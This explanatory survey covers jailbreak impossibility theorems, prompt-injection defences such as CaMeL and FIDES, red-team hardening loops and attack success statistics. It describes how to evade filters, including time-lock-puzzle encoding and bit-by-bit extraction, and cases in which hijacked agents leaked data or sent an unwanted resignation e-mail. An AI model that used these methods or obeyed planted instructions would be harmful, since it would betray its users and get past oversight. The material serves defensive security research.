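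The theorem assumes that P₋ behaves badly after every prompt and stays distinguishable from P₊ however long the text becomes. There is then a prompt that brings the model's average behaviour score, on a scale from −1 to +1, to within ε of the ill-behaved component's level. The number of sentences required is at most

> (1/β) · [ ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4 ]

where β is the average logarithm of the factor by which a sentence favours P₋. Making the ill-behaved component a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β is between 5 and 20 for Llama models, and ln(1/α) between 18 and 30. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives between about one and seven sentences. They had no way to extract the real components, so they used a copy of the model fine-tuned to behave badly. Prompts written by this copy did make Llama 2 13B chat lose its trained behaviour within a few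 sentences.

Wolf and colleagues overstate the result when they summarise it as applying to any behaviour with a non-zero probability. The theorem assumes that the model has a persistent ill-behaved component, and rare harmful outputs do not prove that it has one. For example, a model that ignored its prompt and picked each sentence at random from a fixed list might produce a harmful sentence once in a billion times, and no prompt could make that more likely. The experiments support the assumption for attitudes such as agreeableness, which are quite different from dangerous technical knowledge.

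They also suggest that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect the model. However, the formula gives a length that is enough for an attack. Shorter attacks may exist, so a limit below that length does not guarantee safety.

### Jailbreaks after safety training

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, separate what a prompt is about from how it asks. The attacker may change only the wording. They assume that the model still gives meaningful answers after safety training, rather than the same reply to everything, and that training has not removed the harmful answers it learned earlier. They also assume that the attacker can find a rewording that moves the model's output probabilities towards harmful answers by a distance of up to ε. A jailbreak succeeds if the harmful answers together have a probability of at least p. Their theorem, called "Jailbreak is unavoidable",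 gives this lower bound on the probability that the attacker finds one:

> 1 − γₛ · (1 − Φ(a))

Φ is the same bell-curve share as in randomised smoothing. The number a grows with ε and with the share of possible answers that are harmful. The number γₛ measures how heavily training concentrates models in the region too safe for the attacker to reach, compared with an even spread over all possible output probabilities.

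If 1 − Φ(a) is 0.001 and γₛ is 1, the attacker succeeds with a probability of at least 99.9%. If γₛ is 1,000, the lower bound is zero, which is uninformative. Safety training aims to make γₛ large, so the theorem shows that jailbreaks are likely when training has not made γₛ large enough, but not that training must fail to do so. The assumption about rewordings also gives the attacker much of what the theorem is meant to prove.

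Su and colleagues themselves propose a change to safety training that makes safe answers more likely. Across eleven kinds of attack, including asking directly, it reduced the average attack success rate on HarmBench requests from 42.0% to 37.0%. The improvement is small, but the theory sets no obvious limit on further ones.

### Prompts that a filter cannot read in time

An operator could leave the model as it is and put a filter in front of it. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) studies filters with limited computing power, combined with training that leaves every output possible. The most detailed result on such filters comes from Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They require the filter to run much faster than the model and to pass innocent prompts with high probability, which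 rules out refusing everything.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a long time to solve but that its maker can solve quickly. In one such puzzle, the solver squares a number t times and finds the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes. In a toy version, squaring 2 ten times and dividing by 35 leaves a remainder of 16. Someone who knows that 35 is 5 × 7 can get the same answer with four squarings. In a real puzzle, t can be in the billions and the primes are hundreds of digits long. Cryptographers believe that without the primes, nobody can speed up the calculation much, even with many computers working in parallel.

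An attacker encrypts a harmful request so that solving a puzzle reveals the key. The encrypted request looks like random digits. A program that writes innocent prompts chooses randomly between words, and the attacker uses the encrypted digits to make those choices, so the finished prompt reads like an innocent one. The model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in time, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

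Given the cryptographic assumption, this proves that some models have no adequate fast prompt filter. But the model in the proof has been built to look for hidden messages, which ordinary chat models do not do. An attacker could explain the decoding to an ordinary model in the prompt, but the filter would then receive the explanation too. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them, and cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum that stole over $60 million. The proof is a good reason not to trust a filter in front of a model that might be hiding something, but much weaker evidence that an ordinary model has prompts that a fast filter would miss.

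Two variants let the model cooperate with the attacker through a secret or public key. They cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, a standard definition of feasible computation. Another result covers output filters, including some that run for longer than the model, but only for outputs whose harm depends on the solution to a puzzle that no feasible filter can solve. Ball and colleagues point out that filtering outputs is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. They conclude that safety has to come from inside the model, and none of these theorems covers a defence that changes the model or reads its internal workings.

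### Encoded answers

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, ask whether a filter can judge an output by its meaning. They assume that the model can encode its answer in any reversible way the user describes, and that an encoded answer is as forbidden as the original if the user can decode it. Any harmless sentence can then stand for a forbidden one in some code. "Happy birthday", for example, could stand for a password. A filter that sees only the output and does not know which codes the user has must therefore forbid everything or allow everything.

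The proof by Glukhov and colleagues works for outputs of limited length, unlike their separate argument from Rice's theorem, which they concede does not strictly apply to real computers. But it treats all possible codes as equally serious threats. To design a code in which "Happy birthday" means a particular password, the user must already know the password. A general cipher avoids this problem, but it usually produces text that looks scrambled, which a filter could block. A filter that also reads the prompt might detect the request for encoding. Glukhov and colleagues say their proof does not cover such filters.

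They also describe a stronger attack that needs only two permitted replies. The user asks for each binary digit of the forbidden answer in a separate conversation, and the model gives one reply for 0 and the other for 1. At eight digits per character, a 1,000-character answer takes 8,000 conversations. The attack works only if the model can produce the same forbidden answer each time and follow the instructions exactly. They make an exception for systems restricted to approved combinations of inputs and outputs, but such systems would be much less useful.

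### Existence and the cost of finding an attack

Every password-protected account has an input that lets an attacker in, which is the password itself. Passwords still work because a good one takes too long to guess. An attacker making a trillion guesses a second would need about five billion billion years on average to find a random 128-bit key.

Vassilev acknowledges that his proof gives attackers no method for finding exploits, and in the NIST announcement he says the goal is to make finding new ones cost more than attackers can spend. This advice does not depend on his theorem, since it would be equally good if a perfect defence were possible but nobody had found one. It is useful only if attackers can currently afford to find new attacks and updates raise the cost of finding them.

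There is plenty of evidence that attackers can do this against current systems. Nasr and colleagues defeated all twelve defences they tested, and Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded more often when it searched for longer. These experiments justify continued testing and preparation for failures, even if every impossibility proof is wrong.

The cost of an attack also depends on what counts as success. In the framework of Su and colleagues, an attacker whose prompt produces a harmful answer with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average. If p is one in a million and each attempt costs a tenth of a cent, the average attack costs about $1,000, which could deter a casual attacker but not a criminal group. The attacker also has to recognise the harmful answer among a million replies, which may be hard for technical instructions. But once someone finds a reliable prompt, others can copy it for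 almost nothing. An operator should therefore compare the cost with the budget of the best-funded attacker likely to share the result.

If a system has even one jailbreak, the claim that no attack on it is possible is false. A proof that every useful system has one would therefore refute the claim for all of them and make the search for complete certificates pointless. None of these arguments proves this for useful systems in general. But an operator without a certificate has no basis for the claim, whether or not a jailbreak exists.

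## Guarantees from limiting what a system can do

Even if an operator cannot prove that a language model resists every prompt, they may be able to prove that the system around it will never take certain actions. A program that has no way to delete files will not delete any, even if an attacker controls every word the model writes. The proof concerns ordinary software, so it needs no perturbation set and holds for any text the model reads. This approach suits prompt injection best, because those attacks usually do harm through an action, such as sending a private document to a stranger.

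### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

Security engineers often assume that prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an old and well-understood attack on databases. Websites use the language SQL to send commands to databases. If a site builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type something that the database executes. Parameterised queries solve this problem by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never executes the text.

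In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent of the boundary a database engine enforces between instructions and data. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, whether that text is the developer's instructions or a stranger's e-mail. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to give priority to instructions or by marking which passages are data, but neither method creates that boundary. He therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. This is a judgement about how current models work, not a proof.

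He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged person tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. The designer should assume that an attacker whose text reaches the model can use all of the model's tools, and should rely on safeguards that do not involve a language model. He also passes on the rule that, while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who sends an e-mail cannot order payments, so a model reading the e-mail should not be able to either. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not be suitable for a language model.

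### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates commands from data in the software around the model. Willison (2025) explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The design builds on his 2023 proposal for an assistant with two language models. In one example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the name of the document.

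A privileged model receives this request and a description of the available tools, but never sees the notes. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, along these lines:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
name     = extract("the document Bob asked for", notes)
address  = extract("Bob's e-mail address", notes)
document = fetch(name)
send_email(address, document)
```

The program is complete before any model reads the notes. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs it:

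1. It retrieves the notes and labels them with their origin and the people who may read them.
2. For each "extract" line, it passes the notes to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as an e-mail address. The interpreter labels the name and the address as coming from the notes.
3. It fetches the document, which has its own label.
4. Before sending the e-mail, it checks a policy. The policy might require the address to belong to a known contact who may read the document. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user.

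Suppose an outsider has planted an instruction in the notes, telling AI readers to send him the document. The privileged model never reads the instruction. The quarantined model may follow it, but can only return the outsider's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design would then send the document to the outsider, whereas CaMeL's policy stops the e-mail because the address is not a known contact's.

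The planted text therefore cannot cause the system to add a step to the program, use a tool the program does not mention, or send the document to anyone the policy excludes. This reasoning holds for any string the attacker might write, because the component that chooses the actions never receives it. The set of all strings was far too large for search or interval bounds to cover.

The outsider can still cause some harm by changing the document's name in the notes. Bob may then receive the wrong file, as long as the policy allows Bob to read it.

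### Rules for labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a related Microsoft design called FIDES and define its labels exactly. When the system combines two pieces of data, x and y, the label of the result follows from theirs:

> readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
>
> writers(xy) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read the notes, and Bob, Carol and Dev may read a contract, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Anyone who could write to either source could have influenced the summary.

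The designer can then set two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it. The second allows information to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it. It does not stop an attacker from triggering an e-mail, but it limits what the e-mail can reveal.

An ordinary agent adds everything it reads to a single conversation, so after it reads one untrusted e-mail, the first policy blocks every later payment. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable that the planning model can pass on without reading. If the next step depends on whether an e-mail contains a meeting request, a quarantined model can read the e-mail and return only yes or no. The sender may be able to make that answer false, but a one-bit answer cannot carry an instruction to the planning model.

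Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings, with GPT-4o as the model. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Setting | No defence | Policies only | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
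| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the undefended agent and none against FIDES with its policies. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but they inspected these and judged that none was a real breach. They labelled a field as untrusted if AgentDojo contained an attack that used it. This gave FIDES an advantage it would not have in practice, because an operator has to decide which sources to distrust before seeing the attacks.

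### The tasks CaMeL loses

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces a system's ability to complete tasks vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives its completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run in which none of 629 attacks on an adapted version of CaMeL succeeded, but that version completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack, compared with 59 for the rival design, SecureClaw. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), CaMeL blocked every attack on the banking tasks when its policies were on, but completed only 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as with the policies off.

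These figures come from different models and setups, and the lower ones come from researchers with a competing design. Still, a large loss is likely on tasks like AgentDojo's. Several of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on its contents, for example by paying a bill. A strict policy forbids this because the agent cannot know who wrote the file.

A benchmark score of zero successful attacks shows little about how a defence achieved it. In *The Same Zero* (2026), a filter that removes tools the agent does not seem to need stopped every attack in 576 banking runs, but the agent's task completion rate was only 25.0%, compared with 86.6% without a defence. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needed an action that the program for the user's task would never contain. Fixing the program in advance was enough to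 stop those attacks, so only the other 47 combinations tested the policies.

### Agents that instruct other agents

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, show that it can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. The researchers asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. A second agent read the details from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction, and returned them to the coordinator. The planted instruction did not change either agent's program. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's program sent the summary to Slack as intended, but also e-mailed it to an outside address.

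Their correction, multi-CaMeL, resembles a parameterised query. Each request between agents has separate fields for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. On average, attacks succeeded on 12.9% of tasks without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately. No attacks succeeded with multi-CaMeL. None succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might. They ran these tests without security policies, so the results cover attacks that change the agents' programs, but not attacks that put false data into them.

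The loss in performance seems to be smaller for better models. On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points with CaMeL and another 0.85 with multi-CaMeL. Planning a whole task without seeing the data is difficult, and stronger models may be better at it.

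If an agent stores text, that text can also carry over from one request to a later one. *SPA* (2026) keeps the labels attached to stored results so that the planner does not treat an old attack as trusted.

### Design rules for simpler systems

Many applications do not need a labelled programming language. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this requirement with current models, and recommend building agents for specific jobs.

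A customer-service agent, for example, could choose from a fixed list of actions, such as showing a link to the customer's last order, and never read the results. An agent that collects invoices could have a separate model read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. Instructions in a malicious file could then cause the model to label that file an invoice, but could not make the agent send other files.

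Least privilege, the rule that a component should have only the access its job requires, limits the damage if another safeguard fails. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that needs to search for files. The standard search command on many computers can also run programs, so the agent should get a tool that only searches. The agent's access should never exceed the user's and should usually be narrower.

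They also recommend asking the user to confirm sensitive actions when there is time. This works only if the user reads the request and can recognise a bad one. An attacker who controls a coding assistant may not need approval for a dangerous download, because the assistant can leave a reference to a malicious package in the code for the user to install later. Frequent requests also lead people to approve without reading. Willison mentions that security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. Tallam and Miller would require the strictest approval only for irreversible or external actions, such as bank transfers, and let the agent read low-risk data without asking.

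### Where the guarantees stop

The policy has to be correct. *The Same Zero* describes a safeguard that looked for an action's destination in fields called "recipient", "to", "account", "target" and "email". AgentDojo's e-mail tool uses "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the safeguard missed the addresses. A company with hundreds of tools has to write and maintain hundreds of such rules, and Tallam and Miller expect them to become inconsistent.

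The software that tracks the labels also has to be correct. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can lose track of a secret when the secret determines whether a program skips a step. Suppose a variable starts as "yes", and the program changes it to "no" only if an account balance is low. Otherwise, the variable stays "yes" and keeps its public label, even though it now reveals that the balance isn't low. The number or timing of permitted actions can also reveal a secret. If a program visits a website once for every thousand pounds in an account, the site's owner can estimate the balance by counting the visits. FIDES does not prevent this kind of leak either.

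Garby and colleagues designed a language, LLMbda, to rule out errors in label tracking. They proved, with a computer checking every step, that secret data cannot influence public results except by affecting whether the program finishes. This holds even if an attacker controls the model that writes the program. But the guarantee requires correct labels on all data sources and checks on all sensitive tools, and it weakens whenever the program explicitly declares untrusted data to be trusted.

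The agent they built in LLMbda needs such declarations for useful tasks, and the declarations led to its only failures. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both when the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified and an attacker had replaced the file. The user had requested a payment, and only its details were false. Without the declarations, the system blocked the attack, but it also could not do the task when the file was genuine. CaMeL's developers had found a similar case and placed it outside their threat model.

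False data can do harm even when the agent has no tools. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs and a candidate who adds hidden text asking for approval. The system is only allowed to give a score, but the attacker only wants a particular score. A policy could require a person to read every CV that scores above a threshold, but it could not specify which candidates deserve to score that high.

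These designs also treat the user as trusted, so they do not prevent jailbreaks. If a user asks for weapon instructions and the model writes them, the text itself is harmful, even though the system has used no forbidden tool and sent nothing to a third party. To block harmful answers, a policy would again need a reliable judge of harm.

### Two conditional guarantees

At its best, robust optimisation guarantees the right answer for every input in S(x). CaMeL's guarantee has a different form:

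> for every text t in the data, every action belongs to the program for the user's request and satisfies the policy

A robustness guarantee holds only if attacks stay inside S(x), which the operator usually cannot ensure. CaMeL's guarantee instead requires a trustworthy request, correct software and a policy that covers the harmful actions, and the operator controls the last two. The operator cannot stop an attacker from writing a malicious e-mail, but CaMeL's interpreter can block the system from sending any e-mail that the policy forbids. CaMeL's guarantee is therefore much more useful against prompt injection than one limited to S(x).

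CaMeL also guarantees less than robustness would. A model that was robust to changes in the meeting notes would extract the right document name, whereas CaMeL may send Bob the wrong document without breaking any rule. The policy may also miss harms that its author did not think of, which is the counterpart of the set gap in robust optimisation.

An operator can combine the two approaches by using an adversarially trained model as the quarantined model. The training may make false data less common, though the operator can only measure how often it still occurs, and the policy limits the damage when an attack succeeds. If someone finds a mistake in the policy, the operator can correct it for every possible text, whereas retraining the model on a new attack gives no such assurance.

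## Robustness claims for deployed systems

A browser agent reads pages that strangers wrote, then clicks, types and sends messages for its user. A policy strict enough to rule out every harmful action would also rule out much of what people want from the agent. Its developer therefore also has to rely on training, filters and testing, but has no set that contains every attack. The claims the developer can honestly make to customers depend on how hard it looked for attacks and what it found.

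### The Atlas hardening loop

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company looks for attacks on the agent before outsiders find them:

1. A language model plays the attacker. OpenAI trains it by reinforcement learning, which rewards it when an attack works.
2. The attacker writes text to plant in an e-mail or web page. A simulator runs the agent on this text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise the text several times before settling on a final version.
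3. OpenAI retrains the agent against this attacker, giving priority to the attacks that currently succeed.
4. Engineers use the records to improve the safeguards around the agent, such as monitoring and the safety instructions it receives.

In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an e-mail in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the e-mail, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. Some of the attacks take tens or even hundreds of steps, so the attacker learns only much later whether its text worked. Reinforcement learning can cope with this delay.

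The loop resembles the min-max objective, although OpenAI does not write it as a formula. The attacker model carries out the inner maximisation, and retraining carries out the outer minimisation:

> min over θ of E[ max over a in A of H(θ, x, a) ]

Here x is the user's task, a is the planted text, and H is 1 if the agent does what the attacker wanted and 0 otherwise. The set A contains the attacks the attacker model can find, so the search determines the set, whereas researchers working on images chose the perturbation set before searching it. Nobody can check whether a particular web page belongs to A, and A changes whenever OpenAI improves the attacker. The search gap and the set gap become a single gap containing every attack the attacker model misses.

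Even perfect training would therefore show only that this attacker can no longer find a working attack, perhaps because its search got stuck. OpenAI's attacker does have advantages over outsiders, including a lot of computing power and access to reasoning that the company hides from users. It also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its developer's permission. But OpenAI gives no success rates for before and after the retraining, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

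OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. Attackers keep adapting, and an agent may encounter their instructions in e-mails, calendar invitations, shared documents or any web page. OpenAI's view and David C's similar one are judgements based on experience rather than on a proof such as Vassilev's.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) introduced a stronger attacker. The company trained this model through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. By then, OpenAI's latest models scored so high on common robustness tests that the tests could no longer measure progress.

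OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a partial check for attacks that the training attacker misses. Half of the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training. Other tests used attackers that could adjust their approach over several turns and differed considerably from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models on both kinds of test, which is stronger evidence of generalisation than success against the training attacker would be. However, the unfamiliar attackers also came from OpenAI's own work, so they may miss some of the same attacks.

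Google DeepMind described a similar process in a 2025 report on defending Gemini. Its researchers ran several automated attacks against an assistant with access to a user's private data, then fine-tuned Gemini on successful attacks and tested it again. They put more emphasis on evaluating defences, and found that some that worked against a fixed collection of attacks did much worse when the attacks adapted to them. They also warned that a more capable model is not necessarily harder to attack.

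### Classifiers trained from written rules

A developer can also put filters around the model, as in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, published in January 2025. The "constitution" is a list of rules about what is allowed, such as recipes for mustard, and what is forbidden, such as recipes for mustard gas. Language models use the rules to write many example prompts and answers, and the developers add translations and versions that imitate known jailbreaks. One classifier trained on these examples checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

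Anthropic invited people to attack a prototype designed to withhold the answers to ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, 183 participants failed to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that would get detailed answers to all ten. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic tested a revised version on 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, and 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without its classifiers. The revised version refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computation. Anthropic opened a public demonstration of it in February 2025. Within about a week, four participants had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

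The later jailbreak of the demonstration shows that a claim of "no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours" is little evidence of what a larger group of people will find. The prototype and the demonstration used different settings, so the jailbreak does not show that the prototype would also have failed. The claim is also narrow, because someone who wants the answer to only one forbidden question does not need a universal jailbreak.

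Anthropic's 2026 version evaluates each answer together with the prompt, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A check that uses little computation screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic reported that this design used a fortieth as much computation as its baseline version and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on it and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

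OpenAI also layers refusals learned in training with classifiers and later analysis to detect misuse. On OpenAI's own set of cyber-security jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Success rates in late 2026

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing the tests they ran. Many cards include results from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in which people try to break AI models and uses their attacks as benchmarks. For prompt injection, the usual figure is the chance that at least one of a given number of attempts succeeds, averaged over the harmful behaviours the attacker might want.

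Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15, according to Anthropic's *System Card* for the model (July 2026), as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Later results for other models come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, current to early December 2026, and from iAfrica's summary of it, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

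| Model | Attack | Attempts | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Prompt injection | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompt injection | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompt injection | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Prompt injection | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Prompt injection | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Prompt injection | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |
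| GPT-6.2 Astra | Jailbreak for chemical weapons | 1 | 1.4% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Jailbreak for biological weapons | 1 | 2.9% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Jailbreak for chemical weapons | 1 | 5.7% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Jailbreak for biological weapons | 1 | 6.2% | Gray Swan |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different rates, although both tests used Gray Swan's attacks and allowed 15 attempts. The tests presumably differed in their selection of attacks or their settings. Comparing rates from different developers' cards, such as Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5%, is therefore unreliable. Comparisons within one card, such as Astra's 8.5% with Sol's 27.0%, are more reliable.

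Failure rates also depend on how attempts are counted. In OpenAI's own test of injections from third parties, Astra resisted 99.79% on average, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The resulting failure rate of 0.21% is not directly comparable with the 8.5% figure, which comes from different attacks and gives the attacker 15 chances.

The same model can be very robust in one product and weak in another. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Robustness can also depend heavily on safeguards, which reduced the success rate per attempt against Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*.

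### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then over n attempts

> chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. An attacker who can automate attempts may therefore be more likely than not to succeed, even when the success rate per attempt is very low.

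If the true success rate of attacks were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no successful attack in 3,000 independent trials would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, after n independent trials without a successful attack, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of the scenarios that Opus 5 will meet, the upper limit on the true rate would be about 2.3%. The result is impressive, but one scenario in fifty could still be vulnerable. For the 200 failed coding attacks against Opus 4.6, the limit is about 1.5%.

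These formulas assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a strong attack's success rates at three different numbers of attempts. We can calculate from the first rate what the other two would be if attempts were independent, and compare the results with the reported rates.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Prediction if independent |
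|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If every attack succeeded in 5% of scenarios and no attack succeeded in the rest, the success rate would be 5% whether the attacker made one attempt or a thousand. The screen-use figures for Opus 4.6 show the same pattern. Without safeguards, the success rate reached 78.6% after 200 attempts, but if the attempts had been independent, it would have reached that level after about eight.

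In these tests, the independence formula overestimated the danger of repeated attempts. It can also underestimate that danger, because an attacker can learn from failures and copy what has worked for others. Gray Swan's November 2026 contest suggests that attackers differ a lot. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% broke a model, but only 1,179 participants ever succeeded. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages on average, enough to make at least one success almost certain if every message had an independent 2.8% chance. Many participants probably gave up after a few messages, but differences in skill and technique probably explain part of the result too.

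### Attacks that the test leaves out

The limit of 3/n applies only to attacks like those in the test. Suppose a tester tries 300 attacks of each of ten kinds and the system stops all 3,000. The success rate for this mixture of attacks is probably below 0.1%. The test result would still be correct if an attacker knew of an eleventh kind that worked half the time.

An average can also hide a system's weakness to an attack that the test includes. If one attack in a thousand always works and the others never do, the measured success rate is 0.1%. An attacker who discovers the working attack will use it every time. More trials from the same mix of attacks would make the estimate of the average more precise, but the average would be no better at predicting what this attacker can do.

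In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published by MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight models with public parameters 264 prompts covering eleven kinds of hazard. They then disguised the prompts with known jailbreak techniques and reported results for eleven of the techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that they call the resilience gap.

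The test covers single text messages and excludes longer conversations, images, agents that use tools, and attackers who can see inside the model. Maple and colleagues keep the exact attacks secret, partly so that developers cannot train on them. The secrecy makes a good score more informative, but it also prevents customers from inspecting the attacks.

A small resilience gap also does not show that a model is safe. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, so the five larger ones averaged close to zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised prompts than to undisguised ones. These models may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the disguised prompts or refused because they recognised the style of a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues also found that their automated judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe.

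Judge errors can exaggerate the difference in robustness between two models. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, scored the same answers with a simple program and with a language model. The program gave an attack success rate of 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.8% for the older Llama-3-8B, while the language-model judge gave 18.4% and 17.2%. The program searched for refusal phrases from a list that used only straight apostrophes, so at least 49 of the 102 answers it counted as successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B were refusals with curly apostrophes. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet checked either judge against human labels, so the language-model judge's figures are provisional too.

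### A weak claim and a sound one

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol". This is consistent with the results in the system card, but a customer could not use it to decide whether to let the model handle payments. The overview does not give the attacks, the number of attempts or the remaining success rate. The card contains enough information for a much more useful claim:

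Before GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, testers tried to redirect the model, with its safeguards on, using 1,810 prompt injections from Gray Swan's contests of early 2026. The attacks covered coding, computer use and other tools. The attacker could plant text in material the model read, but could not change the model or its safeguards. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5%. A success could lead to data theft, data loss or an unauthorised payment. The attacks are older than the released model, so someone who designs new ones for it may succeed more often.

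A sound robustness claim specifies which attacks were tested, because the measured result applies only to similar attacks. It also describes the search effort, since a result from three months of work by specialists justifies much more confidence than one from 15 attempts with existing attacks. Finally, it states what access the attacker is assumed to have, because only some attackers have the model's parameters.

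A robustness claim has to include the date of the test, so that customers know how much time attackers have had since then. It also has to identify the exact configuration tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released with two levels of safeguards, so a result for one version may not apply to the other.

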